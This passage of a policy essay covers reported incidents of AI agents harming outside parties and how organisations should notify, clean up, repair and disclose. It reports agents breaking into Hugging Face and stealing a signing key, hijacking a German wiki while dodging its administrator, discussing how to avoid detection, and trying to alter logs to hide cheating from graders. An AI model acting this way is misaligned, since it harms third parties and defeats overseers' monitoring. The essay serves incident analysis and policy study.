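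But the same review calls for officials to explore a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm. A company deciding whether to report could then have to weigh the protection against the risk of prosecution, so parliament would need to clarify which applied. So far, disclosure has not led to charges in Australia. Information Age reports that the federal police had received no formal report of a crime and saw no need for further action against OpenAI at that stage. That is only one case, and the proposed offence did not exist at the time.

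Protection from prosecutors also would not stop the affected party from using the notice to claim for its losses. It probably shouldn't, since the notice may be that party's only evidence.

The remaining objection, that recipients would get too many notices, applies mainly to telling individuals. Organisations reported 197 breaches to Washington State in a single year and sent residents more than 3.5 million notices, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office in *AG’s annual Data Breach Report recommends stronger protections for Washingtonians’ personal information*. That is an average of nearly 18,000 notices per breach, and people who receive several a year may well stop reading them. A duty to tell the owner of each system would produce far fewer notices, because one owner may hold data about thousands of people.

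The number would grow quickly if the law also covered plain scans, such as the thousands in Anthropic's third incident. Limiting the duty to systems that the agent entered, changed or slowed would prevent that increase. The duty would still cover the wikis, whose moderators could see the edits but not who was responsible for them.

A deadline that starts when an organisation becomes aware of an incident also gives it a reason not to look for one. The 72-hour rule would not have shortened the 54 days that OpenAI took to find the Medicare intrusion, and a company that never searched its transcripts would not have to notify anyone. A direct duty to notify would therefore work much better alongside a requirement to keep agents' records and check them for contact with outsiders. Lawmakers could reasonably require more of a laboratory running billions of tests than of a shop with one rented agent.

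## May the organisation clean up machines it does not own?

The responsible organisation should almost never delete a file its agent left on someone else's server without the owner's agreement. The organisation often knows exactly which file it is and may still have the password the agent used, so its staff could log in and delete it within minutes. But a second entry is probably unlawful, even when its purpose is to repair the first.

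### Why good intentions do not give authority

An agent run by Harrowby Parts, the invented distributor from the example notice, logged in to the Tansley Tools stock system and created an account there called "hp-export". Harrowby's staff would like to delete the account before anyone else uses it, but they would have to log in with a password that Tansley never gave them.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The Act exempts lawfully authorised police and intelligence work, but not private repairs. Harrowby could argue that nobody there intended the agent's login, but it couldn't argue this about staff who logged in to clean up, because they would know whose system they were entering. Reading the list of accounts to find "hp-export" would probably count as obtaining information.

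The CFAA also covers damage. The Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021) quotes the statute's definition, "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data or systems. Deleting only the agent's account would arguably improve the system's integrity, but the same can't be said of deleting a report that Tansley's warehouse relies on just because it was stored under that account.

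There are practical objections too. The account's history may be the only record of what it exported, so deleting the account could destroy evidence that Tansley needs. Tansley's investigators would also see a new login from the same intruder and be unable to tell that it was meant to help. If something broke, Harrowby would have neither the backup nor the knowledge to fix it.

### What the police needed before deleting malware

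Governments have removed malware from other people's computers several times. In early 2021, a hacking group that Microsoft linked to the Chinese state broke into servers running Microsoft Exchange, an email program, and left web shells, small files that let an intruder control a server remotely. Owners removed thousands of them, but hundreds remained at the end of March. The FBI told a Texas court that most of the remaining owners were unlikely to remove the files, because they were hard to find or the owners lacked the skill.

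The FBI applied for a warrant under Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. The rule lets one judge authorise remote searches nationwide in an investigation of a CFAA damage offence if the damaged computers are in at least five judicial districts. The warrant covered 14 days from 9 April. The FBI planned to copy each web shell as evidence, then send a command through the shell to delete the shell's file. Staff had tested the command on an FBI server and briefed an outside expert. The warrant did not allow the FBI to copy anything else or change how the servers worked.

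The Justice Department (2021) announced on 13 April that the operation had removed web shells from hundreds of computers. The exact number is blacked out in the published court papers, and the FBI said more cautiously in a notice that it had removed them from as many systems as it could reach. The operation did not fix the flaw in Exchange or look for other malware, which left both tasks to the owners. In its *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, the FBI later relied on the same rule to seek a warrant for infected routers in homes and small offices.

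TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers* reported that the FBI removed the web shells without telling the servers' owners or getting their consent. The FBI had asked the court to delay notice until as late as 9 May, in case the hackers found out and changed the web shells first. The organisation responsible for an AI agent can't use this justification, because it has already stopped the agent and has nobody to hide the cleanup from. It can ask the owners.

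The PlugX case is closer to an AI company's situation, because a private firm had the means to remove the malware and chose not to act alone. PlugX is malware that can spread through USB drives. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that researchers at the French security company Sekoia took over an abandoned address for $7 while infected computers were still contacting it for commands. Sekoia could have replied with a command to delete the malware. SecurityWeek reported that it instead gave its data to police and national response teams in the affected countries and asked them to decide whether to do so, because of the legal implications.

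French judicial authorities then launched a removal operation with Sekoia. In the United States, the FBI tested the commands and obtained nine warrants, the first in August 2024. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the FBI had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the Justice Department. The Hacker News (2024) reported that Sekoia counted 59,475 removal commands sent to 5,539 internet addresses under a legal framework covering 10 countries. That is nearly 11 commands per address, so neither figure is a count of the computers Sekoia cleaned.

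Sekoia proposed two methods, a simple self-delete command and a more advanced method that ran new code and could also clean connected drives. The operation mainly used the simple command, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. This left PlugX on infected USB drives, which someone might plug in later. The simple command was probably still the right choice, since running more code on thousands of unfamiliar computers is more likely to break something.

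The legal basis is less clear for the removal of Emotet, malware that criminals used to install other malware. In January 2021, police outside the United States replaced the Emotet file on servers in their own jurisdiction with a file they had written. Infected computers then downloaded the police file as a routine update, according to the Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. Hasherezade and Segura, who analysed the file for the security company Malwarebytes, cite a report that the police force was Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA). The police had authority over the servers, but the file ran on computers in many other countries.

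The file cut the computers off from the criminals straight away and uninstalled Emotet on 25 April. WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021) says the uninstall removed the entries that started Emotet automatically, but not its other files or any malware Emotet had installed. One step in the uninstaller also failed, according to TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*.

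Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the computers it cleaned. Investigators had identified about 1.6 million that appeared to have been infected between April 2020 and mid-January 2021, including more than 45,000 in the United States. WaterISAC reported that roughly one million were still infected in April 2021. The BKA reported redirecting more than 50,000 systems to police servers, but that was to collect evidence. The 1.6 million probably includes many computers that their owners had already cleaned.

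### Two cleanups that caused new problems

In August 2003, a worm called Blaster spread through a flaw in Windows. Somebody soon released a second worm, Welchia, which entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's fix. Welchia then searched on its own for more computers to infect, which produced enough traffic to disrupt whole networks. Its author had no permission from the computers' owners and no practical way to stop the worm once the damage became obvious.

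An organisation needs more than the owner's consent to clean up a machine, because if it is trying to fix an embarrassing mistake quickly, it can easily release a tool it hasn't tested properly. In 2005, Sony BMG sold music CDs that installed hidden copy-protection software on customers' computers. After an outcry, it offered an uninstaller, which customers chose to run. Researchers found that the web-based version left behind a component that let any website run code on the computer.

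### What the organisation can do without entering anyone's machine

If the agent registered an account itself, the organisation can usually take it over using the login details in the transcript. Staff should change the password, end any open sessions, and tell the service what happened, since an account opened under an invented name may already break its rules. They shouldn't delete the account immediately, because deletion may erase its history and on some services frees the name for somebody else to register. If the account belongs to a stranger whose password the agent found, the organisation has no right to log in and has to go through the owner or the service.

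Staff can treat a collection point the agent set up in the same way. They should stop it accepting new data, copy what it holds, and restrict access to the copy.

The organisation then needs an inventory of everything the agent took, listing each item's owner, when it was copied, every known location, and who has had access. In July, one of OpenAI's agents encrypted a private 16-megabyte archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset on Hugging Face. Searching for the original file name or its contents would not find those parts, so staff have to trace copies through the transcripts. Stolen data in transcripts can also end up in training data for later models unless someone removes it.

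If staff log in to test whether a stolen password still works, that is another unauthorised access. The owner, or the service that issued the password, can check safely. The owner may want the organisation to delete its copies immediately, while investigators may want to keep them. The organisation could give a single encrypted copy to an outside forensic firm, with a deletion date the owner has agreed to, and delete the rest.

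Registries and hosting companies can remove artefacts from their own services, as PyPI did with the malicious package. During the Emotet operation, the FBI notified more than 20 American hosting providers about over 45 compromised addresses, and its overseas staff alerted authorities in more than 50 countries about hundreds more. An AI company doesn't have that network, but it can send the same kind of request to a provider's abuse contact.

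For anything on the owner's machine, the organisation can supply indicators and removal instructions. A short list of commands is better than a program, because the owner can read each command before running it. The commands should copy any file before deleting it, and the instructions should list what they don't remove. Staff should test the instructions on a similar system before sending them out, as the FBI did.

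### Copy, agree, remove, verify

In the July incident, agents left files in a stranger's account on an outside storage platform. OpenAI's responders used what the technical report calls a "controlled process" to preserve the publicly accessible files and then remove them. Preserving the files first mattered because the copies helped connect the incident to Hugging Face.

OpenAI's report does not say who agreed to the removal or how anyone checked it. These steps are easy to skip, because an organisation working on its own systems doesn't need permission. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created inside OpenAI and disabled 311 software repositories. In somebody else's account, they should work in this order:

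1. **Copy.** Save the files that are publicly accessible, with their dates and hashes, and ask the platform to preserve its access logs. If a file is private, ask the owner or platform to copy it.
2. **Agree.** Get written permission from the account's owner, or ask the platform to act under its own rules. The permission should list the files and say who will delete them.
3. **Remove.** Delete only the listed files. The owner should also replace the exposed password, or anyone who has it could put the files back.
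4. **Verify.** Check from outside that the old links no longer work, and ask the platform about cached copies. Look again a few days later.

If stolen passwords are public, the first two steps may have to happen within an hour. A platform can often hide a file immediately without deleting it, which ends the exposure while everyone works out who owns what.

Leaving artefacts in place can be dangerous even after the original agents have stopped. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found a stolen signing key and code that earlier agents had left in an internal software store. They used these to regain administrator access. This happened on OpenAI's own system, but another agent or a criminal could do the same with files left on somebody else's system.

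### When the owner can't be reached

Suppose an agent has left a script on a small clinic's web server that copies every new appointment request to a public page. The clinic is closed for a week, and nobody answers the phone.

The organisation should first look for a way to stop the harm without touching the clinic's server itself. The service that hosts the public page can take it down, which ends the exposure even though the script is still running. The clinic's hosting provider can isolate the server, and its contract usually allows this when a machine is causing harm. Isolating the server would stop patients from booking online, so the organisation should try to have the page taken down first. The national response team or the police may also be able to reach someone at the clinic.

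The case for emergency entry is strongest when none of this works. The organisation caused the harm, knows which file to delete, and could delete it today, while public authorities can take much longer. The Exchange warrant took effect more than five weeks after Microsoft published its report on the attacks, and Sekoia gained control of the PlugX address at least seven months before the first American warrant. Many legal systems also recognise a defence of necessity, which might excuse someone who breaks a neighbour's window to put out a fire.

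Unlike a neighbour who can see a fire through the window, the organisation knows the clinic's server only through the records of an agent that has already misjudged something. It would also be deleting evidence of its own agent's intrusion without supervision. And if companies could decide for themselves when an emergency justified entry, any intruder could use that as an excuse. A court or public authority has no stake in the evidence, can restrict the work to named files, and can require notice to the owner.

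The delay is a problem, but a faster public procedure would solve it better than private entry. The German federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), would let federal police delete attack tools and stolen data on other people's systems. They would generally need a court order to enter a private system without consent. In an emergency, senior police officials could give the order themselves, but it would lapse unless a court confirmed it within three days. Officers would also have to limit their changes to data connected with the attack, as far as technically possible.

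The bill was still before parliament at the end of July (Bundesregierung, 2026). Its definition of a private system centres on devices that reveal a person's private life, so the police might not need a court order to enter a company's server. Both the bill and the American rule require a criminal offence, and it may be unclear whether anyone committed one if an agent acted against its instructions. Lawmakers who want a procedure for agent incidents should therefore base it on the continuing harm rather than on proof of a crime.

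Until such a procedure exists, the organisation should stay out and keep pressing the provider and the authorities. If somebody's life is at risk and nobody with authority can act in time, staff may decide to enter anyway. They should then record every step, touch only the one file, and tell the owner and the police immediately. The entry might still be unlawful, but others could check what staff had done.

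### A control channel the agent left open

Intruders often leave a program on a machine that regularly checks an outside address for new commands. OpenAI's agents left one on Hugging Face's servers that checked a public dataset every five seconds and uploaded its results there. The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies* quotes Hugging Face as saying the agents also used an outside sandbox as "a control, staging, and egress base". Such a program keeps checking after the agents have stopped, so whoever controls the address next may be able to control the machine.

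Shutting down the address is risky, because domain names and server addresses return to the market. A criminal could have bought the old PlugX address for the same $7 that Sekoia paid. It is usually safer for the organisation to keep paying for the address, send no commands from it, and log which machines make contact. The log also helps with scoping. If the channel is a page on someone else's platform, the platform can lock the page and reserve its name.

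The organisation could also use the channel to send a command that makes the program delete itself. Nobody would need to log in, because the machine already fetches instructions through the channel. But the command would still run on someone else's computer. Sekoia turned to the authorities for this step, and the FBI obtained warrants for it. The organisation should send such a command only with the owner's agreement or a court's approval. Otherwise, it can tell the owner where the program is and let them delete it.

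### Should an agent do the cleanup?

When an incident affects hundreds of systems, an agent could work through them far faster than people, using the transcripts to find where to look. But it would need the same permission as a human, and OpenAI's findings about the July incident suggest that it would be a poor choice for work on live systems.

The evaluation behind that incident had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board, 93% were among those 198. The agents apparently looked for ways around the rules mostly when they couldn't complete the task properly. A cleanup task can also be impossible. If the owner has changed the password since the intrusion, an agent told to remove a file from the server may try to break in again.

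OpenAI also found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. No observed attempt to alter the record of their tool use changed the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors saw. An affected party's logs may be much less protected, and an agent told to "remove every trace of the intrusion" could delete the evidence along with the malware.

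An agent can still help prepare by listing the artefacts and drafting removal instructions for each owner. It should work on copies of the transcripts, without internet access or live passwords, and a person should check every entry before the instructions go out. An owner may choose to have its own agent carry them out, but that agent should have access only to the affected system and should ask before each deletion.

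## What must the affected parties repair, and what help do they need?

The owner of an affected machine has to do most of the repair, because the responsible organisation has no right to access that machine. The amount of work depends on what the agent did. If the agent ran its own code on a server, the owner can't be sure which parts of it can still be trusted. If the agent filled a website with posts, the server may be sound, but the owner can still face weeks of work.

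### After unknown code has run

Suppose a small accounting firm learns on a Thursday that an agent ran a program on its file server on Monday. Nobody at the firm knows what the program did.

Staff should first disconnect the server from the network, so that the program can't send out more data or reach other machines. They should leave the server on, because switching it off erases its memory, which may contain the only copy of the program. The firm can't use the server in the meantime, but reconnecting it later is easy.

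Next, staff should preserve evidence by copying the memory and the disk and saving logs stored elsewhere, such as the email provider's sign-in records. They should do this before any scan or repair, because security tools can change files and their dates. If nobody at the firm knows how to copy memory, staff can leave the isolated server alone until help arrives.

Staff then replace every credential the program could have read, which usually means every credential its user account could read. An ordinary account might expose the passwords saved in one browser, while an administrator's account exposes nearly everything on the machine. If one of those passwords gives access to the backup service, the credentials stored in the backups need replacing too. Staff should make the changes from a different computer, because a program still running on the server could read new passwords typed there.

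An intruder can use some stolen credentials to create more. A signing key, for example, is a secret that a system uses to mark access tokens as genuine, so anyone with a copy can make tokens the system accepts. Agents took a signing key from Hugging Face and made their own tokens with it, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's 27 July report by the Italian technology company noze. Changing passwords doesn't stop this, so the owner has to replace the key, which usually logs out legitimate users too.

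The firm should also keep watching for attempts to use the old credentials. A login attempt with a cancelled password suggests that somebody still has a copy, unless it comes from one of the firm's own forgotten scripts.

### Why a clean scan proves little

A malware scanner mostly looks for files and behaviour that resemble known malware. An agent can write a new program for each machine, so the scanner may have nothing to match. If the program ran as administrator, it may also have altered the tools that list files and running programs, in which case the scanner gets false results. Some of what an intruder leaves isn't malware. A scanner would probably treat "hp-export", the account that Harrowby's agent created in the Tansley Tools stock system, like any other account.

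In Hugging Face's investigation, a plain search of the logs recovered only 25% of the exposed secrets because the agents had encoded the data they sent out, noze reports. Investigators recovered the rest once they could decode the traffic. An owner who replaced only the secrets found by the plain search would have left three quarters of the exposed secrets in use.

Reassuring results apply only to what was checked. Dubach calls them "bounded findings" in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The owner should therefore ask which machines, dates and kinds of activity a check covered.

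### Cleaning or rebuilding

Staff can clean a machine by removing whatever they can find that the agent left, or rebuild it by erasing it, reinstalling the software from a trusted copy, and restoring only the data they need. Rebuilding takes longer, but it doesn't depend on finding every trace of the agent.

Suppose cleaning the accounting firm's server takes one day and rebuilding it takes three. If staff miss something while cleaning, a second break-in will take 20 days to put right. With these invented figures, rebuilding is the better choice once the chance of missing something exceeds 10%. Few small firms could be 90% sure that a server was clean after unknown code had run on it as administrator. Cleaning makes more sense when the code ran under a tightly restricted account, or when the agent only logged in and changed a few settings that the owner can list.

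Rebuilding a server from a backup can also fail. If the agent installed a program on Monday, Tuesday's backup would bring it back, so staff need a copy from before the intrusion, and they may not know exactly when it began. An older copy also contains the old passwords and the flaw that let the agent in, so staff have to change the passwords and fix the flaw before reconnecting the server. They then have to restore the work done since the backup, and should copy over documents rather than programs.

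### What Hugging Face repaired

OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of the production machines that process datasets on Hugging Face, took full control of at least one production machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reported these figures in August.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July, lists the first repairs. The company closed the flaws in its dataset processing, removed the intruder's footholds and rebuilt the compromised machines. It cancelled and replaced the affected credentials, and began replacing others as a precaution. It tightened the rules on what its server clusters will run, and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend. Several security tools had picked up signs of them, noze reports, but Hugging Face hadn't connected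 the signals while the attack was under way.

Hugging Face eventually rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*. That figure comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), an industry report to which Hugging Face contributed. The agents had scattered code from their hacking exercises across the company's systems. Staff struggled to tell this code from a genuine rootkit (software that hides an intruder's presence), so they rebuilt any system they were unsure about.

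In a piece for the security training organisation SANS, one of the people who wrote the post-mortem argues that rebuilding from trusted copies is better than reconstructing an attack path that may be "hallucinated". An agent can leave a lot of misleading evidence without intending to deceive anyone. The argument is convincing for a company that can rebuild servers in bulk, but an owner with one old server and no installation files may have to clean it.

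Hugging Face also checked its published software packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) against their expected digests, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents that change if the file is altered. They all matched. The agents had been able to change source code, but the review found no unauthorised changes. The agents had also opened a draft change to one private repository, but the draft was closed before it became part of any release. They had read an internal database without altering it, and network records ruled out bulk copying from it. They had also accessed five datasets containing solutions to the hacking exercises.

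These checks can't undo the copying of the four repositories. The owner of copied code has to search it for passwords and replace them, then look for flaws that a reader could exploit. OpenAI can delete its copies, but the agents had put other stolen data in public places for one another to collect, so Hugging Face couldn't safely assume that OpenAI had the only copies.

Some of the repair also fell to Hugging Face's users. The company advised them to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. This was a sensible precaution, although most users probably didn't need to take it.

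### The help Hugging Face had

Hugging Face hired outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to the police. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company as saying that investigators recovered a record of about 17,600 of the agents' actions from logs in an online sandbox the agents had been using. The actions run from 9 to 13 July. This period starts earlier than the one OpenAI gives for the break-in because it includes preparations made before the agents entered the production systems.

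Nobody could read that many actions by hand, so Hugging Face had AI agents analyse them. The company says this took hours instead of days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. noze identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download. Running it on the company's own servers also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. The company recommends having such a model ready before an incident.

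Few affected parties could do the same. Hugging Face runs an AI platform, so it already had the hardware and people who knew how to use it. More than 130 people signed its technical timeline, besides the four main authors. Hugging Face was also lucky to have the log, because most victims have only their own server records.

### A volunteer against several hundred pages a day

DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, was about 25 years old and had received only about 10 edits in the previous 20 years, according to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*. On 11 May 2026, automated accounts began adding pages. By mid-June, agents were using the site to share information. Some had to answer web research questions within a time limit and left their findings there for others. They also discussed how to get around OpenAI's restrictions and avoid detection, according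 to a Reuters investigation cited in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*.

The site's administrator took the pages for spam and started deleting them. For five days in June, the administrator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. By the end, the site had roughly 1,500 more unwanted pages than at the start. Clearing those at the same rate would have taken another 15 days, even if the agents had stopped at once. At two minutes a page, the deletions would have taken the administrator more than three hours a day.

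The agents also made the work harder. They noticed that the administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and gave some new pages names beginning with "ZZZ" so that those pages would stay up longer. They replaced the front page with their own list of links nine times, and the administrator restored it each time. PCMag reported that they also registered an account that imitated the moderator's name with a Cyrillic letter. OpenAI later confirmed on X that its agents were responsible.

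The wiki let anyone edit it, so the agents didn't need to steal a password. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, still called the activity a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputed. The administrator had to delete the same pages either way, but the label affects who will help. Security firms usually find and remove intruders, which is little help to a site whose software is working as designed.

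In September, the site ended open editing. This stops the flood of edits and does little harm to a wiki with almost no human editors. It would do far more harm to a busy wiki, because it would also restrict many of the volunteers who normally clean it up.

With OpenAI's help, the repair could have been fairly easy. OpenAI was able to stop the agents, and it could have sent a list of the pages and accounts they had created. A short program could then have deleted everything on the list in minutes. If the administrator had a backup from before 11 May, restoring it would have erased almost nobody else's work. But the agents had to stop first, or they would have filled the restored site again.

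That help depended on OpenAI getting in touch. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the activity went undetected until late August, but the administrator had been deleting the pages since June. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks before it became public.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which is much larger, also had work to do after agents' activity that involved no successful break-in. It found edits on its wikis that it attributes to OpenAI's agents, nearly all in test areas that ordinary readers don't see. A few edits targeted the settings of a citation tool, apparently so that agents could use it to fetch data from other sites. The agents also made millions of automated requests. According to Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests*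 (2026), the foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data, but its staff still had to investigate the activity and work out who was behind it. Selena Deckelmann, its chief product and technology officer, said the burden was also falling on smaller organisations. Most of them could not have carried out an investigation like Wikimedia's.

### Repairing software that other people install

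Some affected parties publish software that other people install, so they have to check whether the damage spread to those people. During the Hugging Face incident, agents put a malicious RubyGem (a package of Ruby code) in a stranger's account on an outside storage platform and used it in an attack on OpenAI's own software store. OpenAI reports that another agent added a new tag to an existing repository of container images. People use tags to select which image to download.

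Besides replacing the password, the owner of an account like this needs to compare every package and tag with their own records and remove whatever they didn't publish. They should also ask the platform whether anyone downloaded the agents' files. OpenAI found no evidence of any effect on the platform beyond the use of that account, but the owner can't learn from that finding who might have downloaded something from the account.

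The agents had found previously unknown flaws in the software store OpenAI was using, so JFrog, the company that makes it, had to fix them for all its customers. OpenAI reported the first flaw on 6 July, and later helped JFrog reproduce the problems and test the fixes. OpenAI's engineers could do this well because they had the commands the agents had used.

Agents can also cause damage by pressuring a person. Suppose a volunteer maintains a popular open-source package, and several accounts run by agents urge them to accept a change. The accounts support one another and complain every day that the delay is hurting users. The volunteer eventually gives in, and learns a month later that agents ran the accounts.

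The volunteer now has to remove the change, publish a corrected release and warn the people who installed the earlier one. They also have to recheck every other change they accepted that month. If there were 30 and each took an hour, this would take most of a working week, unpaid. They may also find it harder to trust new contributors, including genuine ones. The most useful help would be a complete list of the agents' accounts and messages, so that the volunteer doesn't have to suspect everyone.

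### When no responder is available

An owner who can't do these repairs may need to hire an incident response firm, but in late 2026 such firms were turning people away. Reuters surveyed 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms about a surge in attacks in October. Guy Segal, the chief executive of the Israeli firm Sygnia, said it rejected as many victims on 29 October alone as it had from January to June (*Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*, The Business Times, 2026).

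Most of the firms reported large increases, many of them between 30% and 100%. Kroll's caseload was 72% higher than in October 2025, and Booz Allen Hamilton's was up 27%. These firms sell protection and have a commercial reason to describe a crisis, but their answers varied. Sophos and Huntress saw no increase in the number of incidents, although Sophos billed 23% more hours. Rapid7 handled 41% more incidents but no more severe ones than before.

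Even a moderate increase in requests for help can leave many victims without it, because responders can only handle a limited number of cases. Suppose a response firm has enough staff for 100 cases a month and normally gets 90 requests. If requests rise by 60%, it gets 144 and has to refuse 44 of them, or nearly a third.

New customers are probably the most likely to be refused. The consultancy GuidePoint Security had five times as many requests for response teams from its regular customers, and a firm in that position will usually help them before taking on new ones. A clinic or a volunteer-run website is unlikely to have a contract with any response firm. While it waits, it can still isolate the affected machine, save its logs and change passwords from another computer if someone explains how.

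### What the responsible organisation should offer

The responsible organisation can often supply what these owners lack. It should start with extracts from the transcript showing every command that touched the owner's system, with its result and its time in UTC. At Hugging Face, such extracts might have helped staff tell exercise code from a real rootkit and avoid rebuilding some machines, although they can't rule out an intruder other than the agent. The extracts should include any details needed to decode data the agent sent out. The organisation should leave out other victims' credentials and say where it has removed something.

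An owner may not be able to interpret the extracts, so the organisation should provide engineers who can. For a wiki, one engineer could write the deletion program in an afternoon and explain it to the administrator. The engineers should work from their own office unless the owner invites them in, and the owner should be free to ignore their advice. It might also help to offer one of the organisation's AI models to analyse the logs. But the owner may not want to send logs containing its passwords to the company whose agent has just broken in, so it should have the option of running the model on its own machines.

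The affected party should be able to choose and appoint an independent response firm at the responsible organisation's expense. The firm would then answer to the affected party and could report findings that the organisation would not welcome. When responders are scarce, an offer to pay later does little for an affected party that can't find a firm to hire. A large laboratory would do better to reserve time with several firms and let affected parties choose among them.

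The organisation should also confirm its findings later, because its investigation will usually continue after the owner has finished the first repairs. For example, a written update after 30 days could list which earlier statements are still correct, which have changed, and any further credentials found since. The owner can use the update to decide whether to rotate anything else, and can show it to customers who ask whether the problem is over.

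### When the organisation investigates itself

A responsible organisation that offers this help also has an interest in the result of the investigation, because it faces lower costs and less embarrassment if little turns out to have happened. It has the transcripts and decides which parts to search and which to share. Even honest staff can stop looking once they have a plausible, reassuring answer.

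After the Hugging Face incident, the security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its key findings. OpenAI describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts retained to assist its outside lawyers. In the United States, that arrangement can sometimes let a company keep an expert's report confidential, so an affected party should ask early whether it will see the results.

Two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, carried out a separate review. Redwood Research says neither organisation took payment from OpenAI, although METR (2026) estimates that they used about $400,000 of free API credits for OpenAI's models. The review's scope is a bigger concern than the credits. OpenAI limited the review to events between 26 June and 13 July, and it didn't cover OpenAI's own investigation process or planned repairs. The review was a reasonable way to study how the agents had behaved,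 but people whose access tokens agents had used in May couldn't learn from it whether OpenAI had found everything done with those tokens.

Affected parties have interests of their own. Hugging Face needs its customers to believe its platform is safe, and noze notes that its timeline is also one party's account, which no independent forensic investigator has confirmed. A small business might overstate its losses, or overlook a second intruder that got in because the business was careless.

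The responder chosen by the affected party should therefore be able to see the original transcripts and network logs that concern its client, not just extracts selected by the responsible organisation. It should decide which dates to examine and give its findings to both sides at the same time. Some transcripts will contain other victims' data or dangerous attack techniques. The responder can read those on the organisation's premises and take away only what its client needs. If the two sides still disagree about what the agent did, the affected party should make its repairs as if the worse account were true while they settle the matter, because a stolen password may still work.

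## When should the public be told, and how much?

A direct notice reaches only the people the responsible organisation has identified. If others may be at risk, the organisation should normally publish a short warning within three days of its first direct notices. It can explain why the agent caused the harm weeks later.

### What a public statement adds

A public statement is the only way to warn some affected people, because the responsible organisation cannot identify them. OpenAI could not match 53 leaked images to the ChatGPT users who had uploaded them, and a company that installs a malicious package through a private mirror may not appear in any log the responsible organisation can see. These people can act on a warning only if it has enough detail for them to recognise that they were affected.

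Anthropic seems to have left the PyPI package's name out of its July account, since an outsider had to work it out. Anyone checking their own machines for the package would have needed the name. The omission probably did little harm if, as Anthropic later came to believe, only security vendors had installed the package.

Publishing details also lets outsiders check a company's account of an incident. A group of state attorneys general (2026) drew on Hugging Face's technical report in an August letter to OpenAI, stressing that OpenAI had identified its own agents only after Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found OpenAI's later report notably less technical than Hugging Face's, which included code and evidence from the company's systems. OpenAI also left out the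 prompt it had given the agents.

Outsiders can sometimes work out what happened without the company's help. The researchers who exposed the agents' activity on the German wiki rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). But they relied on the wiki's public record of every change, which a private company's server wouldn't have.

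Some incidents don't need a public statement. Harrowby Parts, the invented distributor whose agent logged in to a small retailer's stock system, can identify the retailer and the 212 customers in the file. If its checks show that the file went nowhere else, publishing would mainly embarrass the retailer. A laboratory has more reason to publish, even when it has identified everyone affected, because other organisations may be using the same model or the same faulty test environment.

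### OpenAI's framework and its slow track

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected behaviour by its models. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes the process. Any employee can flag a case. The safety and alignment teams then assess what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to publish. They put the case on one of three tracks:

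| Track | Cases | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Need little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Need more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, and may require notices to third parties or a broader safety review | None fixed |

If the time is counted from when an employee flags the case, the two targets are a little over one week and a little over two weeks. The targets can't shorten the time before anyone notices the case. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that the earliest of the six cases dated from October 2025, about eleven months before OpenAI published it.

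OpenAI said it would have put the Hugging Face incident on its slowest reporting track, which it intends particularly for cases involving third parties, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The cases that matter most to outsiders therefore have the weakest deadline. OpenAI aims to report a model that hid a mistake from a user within a few weeks at most, but it has set no date for reporting a break-in at another company.

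OpenAI's reason is that complex cases need more extensive review. This is a good reason to take time over a full report, but not to leave the first statement without a deadline. OpenAI took public responsibility for the Hugging Face incident in its first statement on 21 July, one day after it found the connection. It published its full report 36 days later, on 26 August, and a rushed version would have contained more mistakes.

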